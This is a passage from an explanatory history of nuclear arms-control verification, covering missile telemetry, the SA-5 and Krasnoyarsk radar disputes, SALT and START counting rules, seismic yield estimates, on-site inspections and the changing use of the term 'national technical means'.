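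Telemetry could also reveal how many warheads a missile released. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, ride on a small maneuvering platform called a bus, which adjusts its course for each target before releasing a vehicle. Acceleration readings can show these maneuvers. They can also show the releases, because a lighter bus accelerates faster under the same thrust. When a 3,000 kg bus drops a 200 kg re-entry vehicle, its acceleration rises by about 7 percent. Radars provided a separate check by tracking the objects as they fell.

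These methods measured what one missile carried in one test, but could not show what was inside a particular silo. Perry also warned that a country could design its tests to hide a missile's full throw-weight or its ability to carry MIRVs.

### The SA-5 air-defense missile

Satellites could find a new weapon quickly, but analysts could then disagree for a long time about what it did, as happened with the Soviet SA-5. In July 1964, a CORONA satellite returned film of two launch sites in an unfamiliar pattern, one of them near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia. Analysts issued an alert within four days. A GAMBIT satellite took close-ups in August, but the sites were still under construction and contained no missiles. Chris Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain* uses declassified intelligence estimates to trace the argument that followed.

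The central question was whether the missile could intercept ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. The Soviets eventually deployed it at more than 100 locations with 18 to 30 launchers each, or at least 1,800 in total, while the acknowledged missile-defense system around Moscow had only 64. Even a modest ability to stop warheads could therefore have mattered a great deal.

In February 1966, CIA analysts saw a missile at a Soviet test center with a cluster of at least three boosters and no visible wings, which suggested it was faster than an anti-aircraft missile needed to be. In August 1967, the CIA reported that a shadow had misled them and that the missile did have wings. Since wings work only in air, its main targets were probably aircraft. As further evidence, the CIA cited the radar, which resembled older air-defense radars, and the absence of visible facilities for nuclear warheads.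 Most analysts thought an interceptor would be too inaccurate to destroy a re-entry vehicle without a nuclear warhead.

The military agencies had the same photographs but did not all accept this conclusion. In the 1967 national estimate, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought a missile-defense role unlikely but could not rule it out. The head of Air Force intelligence thought the SA-5 could intercept warheads more than 110 km away, while his Navy counterpart thought it had "negligible capabilities" against ballistic missiles. An internal CIA memo noted that the Air Force stood to gain a new missile if the threat was real, and that the Army would operate any American missile defense. The memo also allowed that the Air Force might have a better motive, since it was responsible for getting its warheads through Soviet defenses.

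Signals from an actual engagement would have been better evidence, but even in the mid-1970s the United States had no recordings of the radar guiding an SA-5 to a target. The dissents had disappeared from the estimates by 1971. During the talks in June 1970, a Soviet official had said that turning the SA-5 into a missile defense would require replacing virtually all its components, as the CIA had been telling American officials for years.

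The ABM Treaty dealt with the remaining doubt by prohibiting tests of air-defense equipment "in an ABM mode." In a unilateral statement, the United States said that such tests would include, for example, firing a missile-defense interceptor from an air-defense launcher or testing an air-defense missile against a re-entry vehicle. Analysts then had to look for particular events at test ranges, which was easier than estimating everything a missile might be able to do. It was still difficult. General Allen worried about missing telemetry and expected photographs to be of little help in identifying a disguised interceptor.

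SA-5s that NATO acquired through German reunification helped confirm that the missile could not intercept ballistic missiles. By then, the mistaken fear that it could had been expensive. In November 1964, the United States decided to deploy MIRVs, partly because many warheads could exhaust a large defense. The Minuteman III program alone cost about $12 billion.

### A ban on testing multiple warheads

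A ban on MIRV tests looked attractive because a MIRV was easiest to detect before it entered service. An American participant in the talks told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that a test ban was "the real handle" on verifying a wider ban. American officials proposed limits on testing and deployment, according to the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972). The Soviets proposed limits on production and deployment but would not accept the inspections that a production limit required.

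The American verification group considered prohibiting the release of multiple objects in space, but such a ban would also have covered American spy satellites. CORONA and GAMBIT each carried two re-entry vehicles for returning film, and HEXAGON would carry four and release them about a week apart.

Allen, then a colonel, tried to find a definition that covered the weapons but exempted the satellites. One possible distinction was how quickly an object slows in the atmosphere. This depends on its ballistic coefficient, *β* = *m*/(*C*<sub>d</sub>*A*), where *m* is its mass, *C*<sub>d</sub> measures how much drag its shape creates, and *A* is its frontal area. Film capsules had a low *β* and slowed at high altitude, while warheads usually had a high *β* and stayed fast until much lower. But a country could test a multiple-warhead system with re-entry vehicles of almost any *β*.

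The other observable features had similar problems. Film capsules varied greatly in weight, and a country could test MIRVs with almost any weight. Both kinds of system used small engines. The time and place of release did not distinguish the two either, perhaps because a country could practice releasing warheads from a satellite. Allen concluded that none of these features would support a precise and verifiable ban.

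Meceda considered a different approach, in which each side would challenge changes in the other's established satellite practices. The first launch of a HEXAGON satellite would have given the Soviets grounds for a challenge, because it carried four re-entry vehicles, twice as many as its predecessors.

Allen's analysis shows that a general ban on releasing several objects was unworkable, but a narrower ban might have worked better. It could have covered only missiles that release re-entry vehicles on separate paths during a ballistic flight, and exempted satellites. A country might then have tested a release mechanism in orbit, though this would have been a poor substitute for testing the whole missile. Perry thought such substitutes could sometimes be enough, since both countries had deployed missiles before testing them fully.

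Sources also disagree about whether the two governments ever had a real chance to ban MIRVs. Potter (1977) dismissed the belief that a verifiable ban had been feasible before 1970 as a myth. The United States had begun testing in August 1968, over a year before the talks opened, so a test ban would have left it with a tested system and the Soviet Union without one. The WGBH interviewee said that senior Soviet officials thought Moscow would have accepted this. But *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) notes that Nixon and Kissinger rejected a complete ban on testing and deployment, and the briefing notes describe MIRV as the only offensive program the United States had under way. Weak sensors were therefore only part of the reason that SALT I did not limit MIRVs.

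Once the Soviets had MIRVed missiles of their own, American analysts looked for signs of them in the silos. Weiss (1973) reported in *SALT Verification Panel Meeting*, a State Department memorandum, that the CIA expected two of the new missiles to require modified silos and a third to require a new silo. The DIA was less confident. Silo changes were useful only if every MIRVed missile needed them. In 1977, Perry wrote that the ability to distinguish MIRVed missiles from similar single-warhead ones by national technical means was "nonexistent."

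### Counting by type

SALT II avoided the need to look inside each missile by treating all missiles of a type alike. Under the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, if a country had flight-tested a type with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some carried a single warhead. The Soviet SS-19 had flown with both single and multiple warheads, so all SS-19s counted as MIRVed. All launchers of a type that a country had tested with MIRVed missiles also counted, except those used only for tests and training.

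The rule could overcount, but it required analysts only to identify the type of launcher and know its test history. In two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles closely resembled silos for MIRVed ones, so the treaty counted every ICBM launcher in both fields as MIRVed. Any launcher that either side later built or substantially changed had to have external features showing which kind it was.

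The treaty also limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more re-entry vehicles than that type had carried in any test by May 1, 1979. The limit was ten for the Soviet SS-18 and six for the SS-19. SALT II set no ceiling on total warheads, but because it allowed each side at most 820 launchers for land-based MIRVed missiles and ten warheads per missile, neither could deploy more than 8,200 warheads on them.

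From May 1979 on, the treaty counted each maneuver for aiming and releasing a re-entry vehicle, whether or not the missile released anything, because a country might otherwise have tried to practice releasing twelve warheads while actually releasing ten. Telemetry could reveal those maneuvers. The American Trident C-4 had released seven re-entry vehicles in a test before the cutoff, so the treaty listed it at seven. It would have been listed at eight if simulated releases had counted.

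The largest number of re-entry vehicles tested on a missile could be much higher than the number in service. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven but deployed it with no more than three, and it promised in the treaty not to exceed three in future tests or deployments. The Soviets could check the tests, but for deployment they had to assume that American commanders would not trust a configuration that had not flown recently.

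START I went further by assigning each missile type a number of warheads and using those numbers to calculate a total. According to the State Department's *START Treaty*, an agreed memorandum lists the numbers for existing types, while a new type is generally assigned the largest number of warheads it has carried in a flight test. If a type counted as ten, 100 deployed missiles counted as 1,000 warheads, even if some carried fewer. START I also required launch canisters for different types of ICBM to look different, so that observers could tell which number to apply.

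### Making aircraft look different

Bombers presented a similar problem because a tanker or patrol aircraft could share a bomber's airframe. SALT II let a country leave such an aircraft out of the count if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The difference had to be visible to national technical means and affect what the aircraft could do, so a lack of bomb-bay doors might qualify but new paint would not. The Soviet Union agreed to make such changes to 31 Myasishchev tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

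The standard was lower for existing bombers, where any externally observable difference was enough to distinguish versions that carried long-range cruise missiles from versions that did not. The United States added a rounded fairing to the wing roots of B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, which identified them in photographs but had nothing to do with launching the missiles. The other side therefore had to take the count partly on trust, since a bomber without the fairing might still be able to carry the missiles.

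The treaty also made an exception for the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber. The two governments agreed to treat it as a different type. Visible differences were useful evidence, but the governments still had to negotiate which aircraft needed to have them.

### Displaying mobile launchers

Mobile ICBMs were harder to count than silos because satellites could photograph the same launcher in two places on different days and miss another entirely. A protocol to SALT II banned their deployment through the end of 1981. START I permitted them but added cooperative measures to make them easier to count by satellite.

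START I confined road-mobile launchers at their bases to declared areas of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. Under Article XII, either side could select areas at one of the other's bases and ask for the launchers there to be displayed. The host had to open the shelter roofs and place the launchers beside the shelters or halfway out of them. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after the request. Each side could make a total of seven requests a year for displays of road-mobile launchers, rail-mobile launchers or bombers.

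The short notice made it difficult to bring in launchers from elsewhere to fill a gap or to move surplus ones away unseen. But the displays covered only the declared bases and would not reveal a launcher hidden in a forest. The rules on location helped to detect those launchers. Launchers could leave their areas only for purposes the treaty permitted, so a photograph of one far from any declared area, with no notice of a move, would be evidence of a violation even if nobody knew the total number.

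## How monitoring evidence became a judgment of compliance

A photograph of a mobile launcher far outside its declared area was evidence of a violation, but someone still had to decide whether a violation had occurred. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) draws on a State Department report to the Senate to outline how the United States made such decisions under the SALT I agreements. Intelligence agencies compared their findings with the wording of the agreement. If the Soviet Union might be breaking it, a working group of the National Security Council sent recommendations to the president, who decided whether to raise the matter with Moscow. If he chose to, American officials could raise it privately in the Standing Consultative Commission. The commission had no power to rule on a dispute, so its members could only ask questions, answer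 them and report home.

In 1973, American surveillance found about 150 new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet ICBM fields. The silos were cylindrical, with blow-away doors and suspension equipment like a launcher's, and the Interim Agreement prohibited new ICBM launchers. The Soviets said they were launch control centers. The two sides discussed the silos through 1975 and 1976, and in early 1977 the United States closed the matter because its own intelligence supported the Soviet explanation. The finding covered only how the Soviets were using the silos at the time. The Heritage Foundation, which was skeptical of the SALT agreements, worried that the silos could later hold missiles.

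Sometimes the side at fault raised the problem first. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers it had to give up in exchange for new submarine missiles. Before the Americans could complain, Soviet representatives admitted that 41 launchers were late and promised to finish by June 1. They also agreed that no more missile submarines would begin sea trials until then. The State Department later reported that the Soviets had met both conditions.

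The American procedure was still similar in 2005, when Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, described it in a speech, *Are Our Old Concepts of Verification Obsolete?* (DeSutter, 2005). In her account, officials establish exactly what a treaty requires and look for several independent sources of evidence. When they have serious doubts, they say so in their finding, and they try to distinguish deliberate violations from accidental ones. The president makes the final judgment.

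### How much doubt is acceptable

No monitoring system detects everything, so a government has to decide how much doubt it will accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and both sides expected a treaty to allow some inspections of suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year, while Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate and that neither came from a technical expert.

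Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs left 50 unexplained events a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose among the 50 at random. Three inspections would have a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. But calculations like this can't determine whether a 28 percent risk of exposure is enough to deter cheating, or how much a few small secret tests would matter. Moscow also had to consider that each additional visit was an opportunity for espionage.

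Daley slightly understates the role of science. Washington had earlier asked for 20 inspections a year and lowered its demand partly because new research indicated that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than American experts had assumed. Seismology could narrow the range but not settle the choice between three and seven inspections. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

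The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations later accepted some doubt about compliance under a standard they called "adequate" verification. The Carter administration conceded that some cheating might go undetected, but said that the United States would discover any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance, and would do so in time to respond. The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification and presented it as a stricter standard. DeSutter defines effective verification as reasonable confidence of detecting a violation in time to reverse it or deny the violator its benefits.

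These definitions are closer than the political argument over them suggested, since both depend on having time to respond. DeSutter's also considers the other party's compliance record, so the same satellites might verify a limit effectively with one country but not with another. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, wrote in 1988 that verification stops being adequate when a treaty's risks outweigh its benefits, and called this a political judgment. By that reasoning, a ban on all nuclear tests could be adequately verifiable even if the smallest tests might escape detection.

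Congress has limited how optimistic officials can be when they assess a treaty. Under the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance*, the secretary of state must report how far each agreement can be verified, and must assume that the other party could use any concealment "not expressly prohibited" and could change its standard practices to make verification harder. The rule applies to whether a treaty can be verified and does not require officials to presume guilt when they investigate a particular case.

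The Threshold Test Ban Treaty does not ban concealment, so under the rule an assessor must consider whether the other side could muffle a test in a large cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that nobody could secretly build a cavity big enough to hide a test above 10 kilotons. The assumption therefore matters little for the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, but it would matter a great deal for a 2-kiloton limit. In 1999 Congress also deleted the word "adequately" before "verified," which left the section without a named standard.

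### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar in the interior might help guide interceptors. Such radars took years to build, so detecting one would give early notice of a nationwide missile defense. But radars for tracking objects in space could be built anywhere.

In July 1983, American analysts identified a large phased-array radar under construction at Abalakovo, near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a declassified report, places it about 760 km from the nearest border, pointing northeast across Siberia. Analysts compared it with similar radars and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. Satellite monitoring had therefore missed a site with a planned 86-meter-high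 building for at least two years, but analysts still found the radar well before the Soviets could finish it.

Photographs established the radar's location and the direction it faced, but its legality depended on its purpose, so the analysts looked for clues in the tilt of its antennas. The antennas leaned back 20 degrees, as on other Soviet early-warning radars, an angle suited to following warheads from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it. Soviet satellite-tracking radars combined antennas at several angles, from 20 to 80 degrees, to cover the whole sky, and Moscow's missile-defense radars tilted at 25 or 30 degrees. The center concluded that the new radar was for early warning, which made its location illegal.

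Others drew different conclusions from the same location. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) pointed out that a radar so far inland would detect an attack late, and suggested that the Soviets meant to use it to direct weapons against satellites, which would arguably have been legal. Twenty senators wrote to President Reagan in 1988 that the location reduced warning time by at least six minutes, which suggested to them that the radar was for directing missile defenses.

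The Soviet government maintained that the radar would track objects in space. In January 1984, Reagan told Congress that it "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). In an internal note, a Communist Party arms-control specialist conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faces inward (Katayev, 1986).

Even a visit to the site did not settle the argument. In September 1987, a congressional group spent four hours there and said that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*. The administration replied that nothing the visitors had seen changed its assessment. The next month, Mikhail Gorbachev told the Americans that construction would stop for a year. But Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, noted that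 only interior work remained, so it would be hard to tell whether the Soviets had stopped.

By July 1988, Reagan's advisers no longer doubted that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but they disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted to declare the radar a "material breach," which under international law would let the United States suspend all or part of the treaty. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, sent the president a paper containing both sides' arguments, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. In it, supporters warn that doing nothing would show Moscow that Washington was not serious about compliance. Opponents answer that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and that declaring a breach without acting on it would look weak. At a review of the treaty that August, the American delegation called the radar a "significant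 violation" and left open the possibility of declaring a material breach later.

The Soviet Union admitted the violation the following year. Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state in September 1989 that the facility was an early-warning radar. The Soviets had built it inland because that was easier and cheaper than building at a permitted site in the far north, such as Norilsk, which had brutal weather and no infrastructure. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that in October Shevardnadze publicly called the radar an "open violation" of the treaty. By May 1990 the Soviets had begun to take it down.

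The photographic analysts, not the senators or the Federation of American Scientists, had thus been right about the radar's purpose. Getting the radar removed also required diplomatic pressure. Washington had refused to conclude a START treaty until Moscow corrected the violation, and Gorbachev wanted that treaty.

### Encrypted missile tests

The dispute over telemetry was harder to settle because SALT II banned encryption only when it impeded verification, and the two governments never agreed on when it did. During the negotiations, the CIA wanted a complete ban, which would have restricted American tests too. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American negotiators also hesitated to discuss telemetry in detail because they might reveal how much the United States could intercept and understand.

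In July and December 1978, the Soviets heavily encrypted two tests of their SS-18 missile and for the first time hid data that helped analysts estimate its throw-weight. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent the Soviet ambassador a note that named these tests as examples of encryption that impeded verification. The ambassador accepted the note, but Moscow would not directly acknowledge that the treaty would prohibit such encryption.

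From 1981, the Soviets encrypted much of the telemetry from several new missiles, including the SS-25. Press reports put the encrypted share anywhere from 30 to 98 percent. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM, and the Soviets had already declared the SS-24 as theirs. They described the SS-25 as a version of an older type. The SS-25 was legal only if its throw-weight and main dimensions were within 5 percent of the older missile's. Its re-entry vehicle also had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, a rule meant to prevent a quick conversion to several warheads.

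With limits this tight, missing data could change the judgment of compliance. For example, a 450 kg re-entry vehicle would make up 45 percent of a 1,000 kg throw-weight, which would break the rule, but 51 percent of an 880 kg throw-weight, which would comply. The American finding on the SS-25's re-entry vehicle rested on the only test for which the United States had the necessary data.

The Reagan administration hesitated for months before raising encryption in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983, reportedly because it did not want to legitimize a treaty the United States had not ratified. The Soviets offered to discuss the matter if the Americans specified which channels they needed. The Americans replied that the Soviets already knew. The Federation of American Scientists thought the Americans should have given a list, since naming channels that were already encrypted would have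 revealed little. That is reasonable, but a list would also have implied that the Soviets were free to encrypt everything else, including data on accuracy that American intelligence wanted for other purposes.

In January 1984, the administration declared the encryption a violation, without the hedging it applied to the radar. The Federation of American Scientists, which doubted most of the administration's charges, thought this one was probably justified from the American point of view. The public accusation may have made a private settlement less likely. *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration*, a study of the commission, argues that public charges of Soviet cheating made it harder to have useful discussions there.

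The two governments never resolved the dispute. The United States abandoned the SALT II limits in 1986, and Reagan's 1987 report to Congress no longer covered them. START I avoided a similar dispute by generally prohibiting encryption, so a government alleging a violation no longer had to explain which data mattered.

### Soviet tests near 150 kilotons

The United States also accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. The dispute was about how to convert the strength of a seismic wave into an explosive yield, not whether the tests had taken place.

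Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the relation as

*m* = *A* + *B* log<sub>10</sub> *q* + *bias*

where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *q* is the yield in kilotons. The constants *A* and *B* come from past explosions of known yield, and the values the United States used are classified. The bias term corrects for geology. The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site is unusually hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore registers a higher magnitude than an equal one in Nevada.

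American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to its seismic waves, they estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that *A* is 4.0, *B* is 0.75 and the bias in Kazakhstan is 0.35. A 150-kiloton test in Nevada would have a magnitude of 4.0 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 5.63. The same test in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of 5.98. An analyst who used the Nevada formula without a correction would calculate that log<sub>10</sub> *q* = (5.98 − 4.0)/0.75 = 2.64, which gives about 440 kilotons. A legal test would appear to be almost three times the treaty limit. The table shows how the estimate depends on the correction the analyst chooses.

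| Correction for geology (magnitude units) | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| None | 440 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 240 kilotons |
| 0.30 | 175 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 130 kilotons |

The first American estimates of some Soviet tests were as high as 400 kilotons. The government began correcting these estimates downward in 1977–78 and later increased the correction, but many seismologists still thought it too small. A study by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, found nine Soviet tests above the 150-kiloton limit even after a correction, one of them just over 300 kilotons. Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden, two seismologists who had worked with the agency, relied more on surface waves, which depend less on local geology. They concluded that no test had exceeded the limit.

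A Defense Department chart seemed to show the largest yields in Kazakhstan doubling between 1978 and 1979. Senator Jesse Helms and others suspected that Moscow had learned of the new American correction and raised its yields to take advantage of it. Sykes and Evernden instead found a gradual rise over three years. They suggested that the Soviets were moving their larger tests to Kazakhstan from an Arctic island and checking how much each increase shook a nearby city.

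Random error would also have put about half of the estimates above 150 kilotons even if every Soviet test had been exactly that size. Van der Vink and Paine report that, with the best correction, a few estimates exceeded the limit, but all were within the range expected from compliant tests. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. In 1984 the administration found only a "likely" violation, based on ambiguous evidence, but even that now looks too strong.

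Ratifying the treaty would itself have improved the evidence, because both countries would then have had to exchange the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area so that the other side could calibrate its formula. The Reagan administration would not seek ratification without stricter verification, partly because it feared that the Soviets could falsify the data. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other country's test site, using instruments placed close to the explosion. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with a new protocol on verification, in September 1990.

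Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which favored such a ban, but the history of the limit partly supports their argument. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had first recommended 75 kilotons, which seismographs could also have monitored easily. The US government chose 150 kilotons mainly to protect its own weapons program.

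### Why treaties added inspectors

By the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted limits that satellites alone could not verify. The INF Treaty banned missiles that a factory could assemble indoors and ship in closed containers, and START I limited mobile missiles whose total number was hard to establish from photographs. The Soviet Union had long refused intrusive inspections, but Gorbachev accepted them. The United States then scaled back some of its demands, partly because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American sites.

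The Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, shows why inspectors were necessary. It had produced the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and still produced the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages, and both left the plant in canisters. A satellite might photograph every railcar leaving the plant and still not show which missile was inside.

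The treaty therefore allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the plant and watch its gates around the clock. They could measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and look inside a few canisters each year. From 1990 they used an X-ray machine to check the missile's second stage, whose size distinguished an SS-25 from an SS-20. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

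START I extended monitoring of this kind to plants that made mobile ICBMs. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the treaty's 74-page inspection protocol as part of by far the most detailed verification system up to that time. Inspectors could keep a running total by counting missiles as they left the factory, without having to find each launcher in the field.

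Inspectors at Votkinsk could not discover a second, secret plant, though. DeSutter warns that inspections provide information only about the agreed places and times, and that finding nothing there does not rule out a violation elsewhere. Satellites and other national means were still needed to search the rest of the country.

INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence when it accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. It kept much of the evidence secret, and Russia was still denying the charge when the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should raise such concerns early and confidentially, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public.

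### Giving secret evidence to international inspectors

The two superpowers could each keep their evidence secret and act on their own judgment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, has to persuade many governments. It has no spy satellites of its own, so it depends partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared facilities (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Before 1991, Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while the agency was inspecting its declared sites.

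North Korea was an early test of this arrangement. In 1992, the agency's samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites that the North Koreans appeared to have disguised. The agency's governing board saw the photographs in a closed meeting in February 1993 and demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused, objecting to the use of intelligence from a hostile state, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The photographs were persuasive largely because the agency's own measurements also indicated that North Korea's declaration was incomplete.

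Evidence about Iran raised a different problem. In 2005 the United States showed the agency documents, reportedly from a stolen laptop, that described work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. The agency reported in 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and could not give Iran copies. Withholding copies protected the source, but it let Iran say it could not answer evidence it had not been allowed to examine. The agency concluded only in 2015, using its own findings and information from several countries, that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003.

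The national intelligence on Iraq was wrong. In February 2003, Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. His evidence included satellite photographs. One showed a truck beside a bunker, and he identified the truck as a decontamination vehicle for chemical weapons. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, replied that the two photographs of that site had been taken several weeks apart and that the reported movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

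The United States had also given the IAEA documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The agency could check the texts themselves and found within weeks that they were fakes. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before its date. The agency told the Security Council on March 7, but the invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

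In 2005, a presidential commission examining the intelligence failure found that analysts had relied heavily on tanker trucks as a sign of chemical weapons, although such trucks also had ordinary uses. Analysts had also reported increasing activity at suspected sites, but the commission found that part of the apparent increase may have occurred because satellites had begun photographing those sites more often.

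## Where official documents have dropped the term

Two US military publications stopped using the term "national technical means" in 2019, 47 years after American officials began using it for their monitoring systems. The May edition of the Defense Department's dictionary of military terms listed the abbreviation NTM, for "national or multinational technical means of verification," but the June edition did not. The other publication, an Army space manual, used a different name for the satellites. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out the dictionary's deletion in November, shortly after the manual came out.

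The U.S. Army manual *Army Space Operations* (2019) calls reconnaissance satellites "National Reconnaissance Office overhead systems," or NOS, "formerly referred to as national technical means." It defines them as space-based sensors that collect data to support intelligence analysis. This definition has no connection to treaties and is much narrower than the treaty term, which also covers seismographs, ground radars and listening stations.

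The Federation of American Scientists found no explanation for the renaming and no sign that anyone called the satellites NOS outside the manual. The Army was also inconsistent about the name. The manual's table of new, modified and rescinded terms omits the renaming, its glossary omits NOS, and a later chapter refers to "national overhead systems."

### How far the change extends

The abbreviation did not return to the dictionary soon afterward. The November 2021 edition of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* lists neither NTM nor NOS. The department takes its abbreviations only from the glossaries of joint publications, the manuals that all the armed services share, so the absence of NOS suggests that the Army's name had not spread to them.

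The State Department was still using the old term in 2019. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) includes passages from the department's annual compliance report that describe the INF Treaty as relying on "national technical means of verification (NTM)," notifications and inspections. The department consults the Joint Chiefs of Staff on this report, and the Joint Chiefs' staff publishes the dictionary. A government-wide decision to retire the phrase is therefore unlikely, although officials may have drafted the passages before June.

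Specialists also still use the term. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list NTM among the abbreviations in a report on nuclear monitoring and verification. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the phrase in their 2026 study of AI inspections. The NRO uses it less, and in its official history credits "NRO systems" with making the arms-control agreements possible.

The phrase "national technical means" remains in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, since editing a dictionary does not change the treaty's text. All the evidence of a change comes from the US military, so it does not show whether British, Russian, Chinese or United Nations officials have also dropped the phrase.

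### Possible reasons

The dictionary deletion may have been routine. According to the 2021 edition, the U.S. Department of Defense does not manage abbreviations centrally. If the same rule applied in 2019, NTM would have dropped out once editors revised or withdrew the last joint publication that listed it, without anyone deciding to retire the phrase. This is only a guess, and it can't explain the Army manual's deliberate description of the name as a former one.

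Official documents may also have dropped the term because governments no longer need a euphemism for the satellites. *Vigilance from above* (Canan, 2011) recounts that the United States declassified the existence of the NRO on September 18, 1992. But negotiators still put the phrase into the test-ban treaty in 1996 and New START in 2010, so openness had not made it obsolete. They also still had a reason to be vague, because the NRO's current programs remain highly classified.

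The satellites' many other uses are a better explanation for the Army's choice. SIPRI's *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, a 1991 study of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, cites an estimate that arms control took up only 10 to 20 percent of American NTM intelligence capability. The Army had been exploring battlefield uses for national satellites since the early 1970s. In an undated fact sheet, the NRO lists tracking terrorists and drug traffickers, supplying data for military targeting, and assessing natural disasters. These uses don't involve verifying treaties, so a name based on the satellites' operator makes more sense. They were decades old by 2019, however, so they explain the new name better than its timing.

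The growth of commercial imagery is the weakest explanation for the change. The Army's new name applies only to the NRO's satellites, and the manual covers commercial imagery separately. In a brochure, the NRO (2023) still distinguishes "national" from "commercial" systems, even though analysts increasingly combine data from the two. Commercial satellites are more relevant to the old phrase's implication that monitoring from space belongs to states.

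### Monitoring by companies, researchers and small states

According to SIPRI, of the twenty-two states that signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), only the United States and the Soviet Union had their own non-commercial satellites that could photograph the others. The French commercial satellite SPOT had a resolution of 10 m, enough to make out a large building. The best American and Soviet satellites could resolve about 10 to 15 cm, enough to identify a tank in the open.

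Since then, the gap between commercial and spy satellite images has narrowed. Korda (2026) writes in *Eyes in the Sky* that several companies now offer images at 25 cm or better, compared with about one meter in 2010, and that others can photograph the entire globe every day at 50 cm. The performance of today's spy satellites is secret, but if the best still resolve 10 to 15 cm, commercial images, once 70 to 100 times coarser, are now about twice as coarse.

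Korda's colleague at the Federation of American Scientists, Hans Kristensen, made one of the best-known discoveries from commercial satellite images. He matched features in a short Chinese state television video of a military exercise to satellite pictures and found a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometers. Inflatable domes hid the silos under construction there but made such sites easier to recognize. Within a month in 2021, researchers had used the domes to find three more silo fields in northern China, with room for 320 silos.

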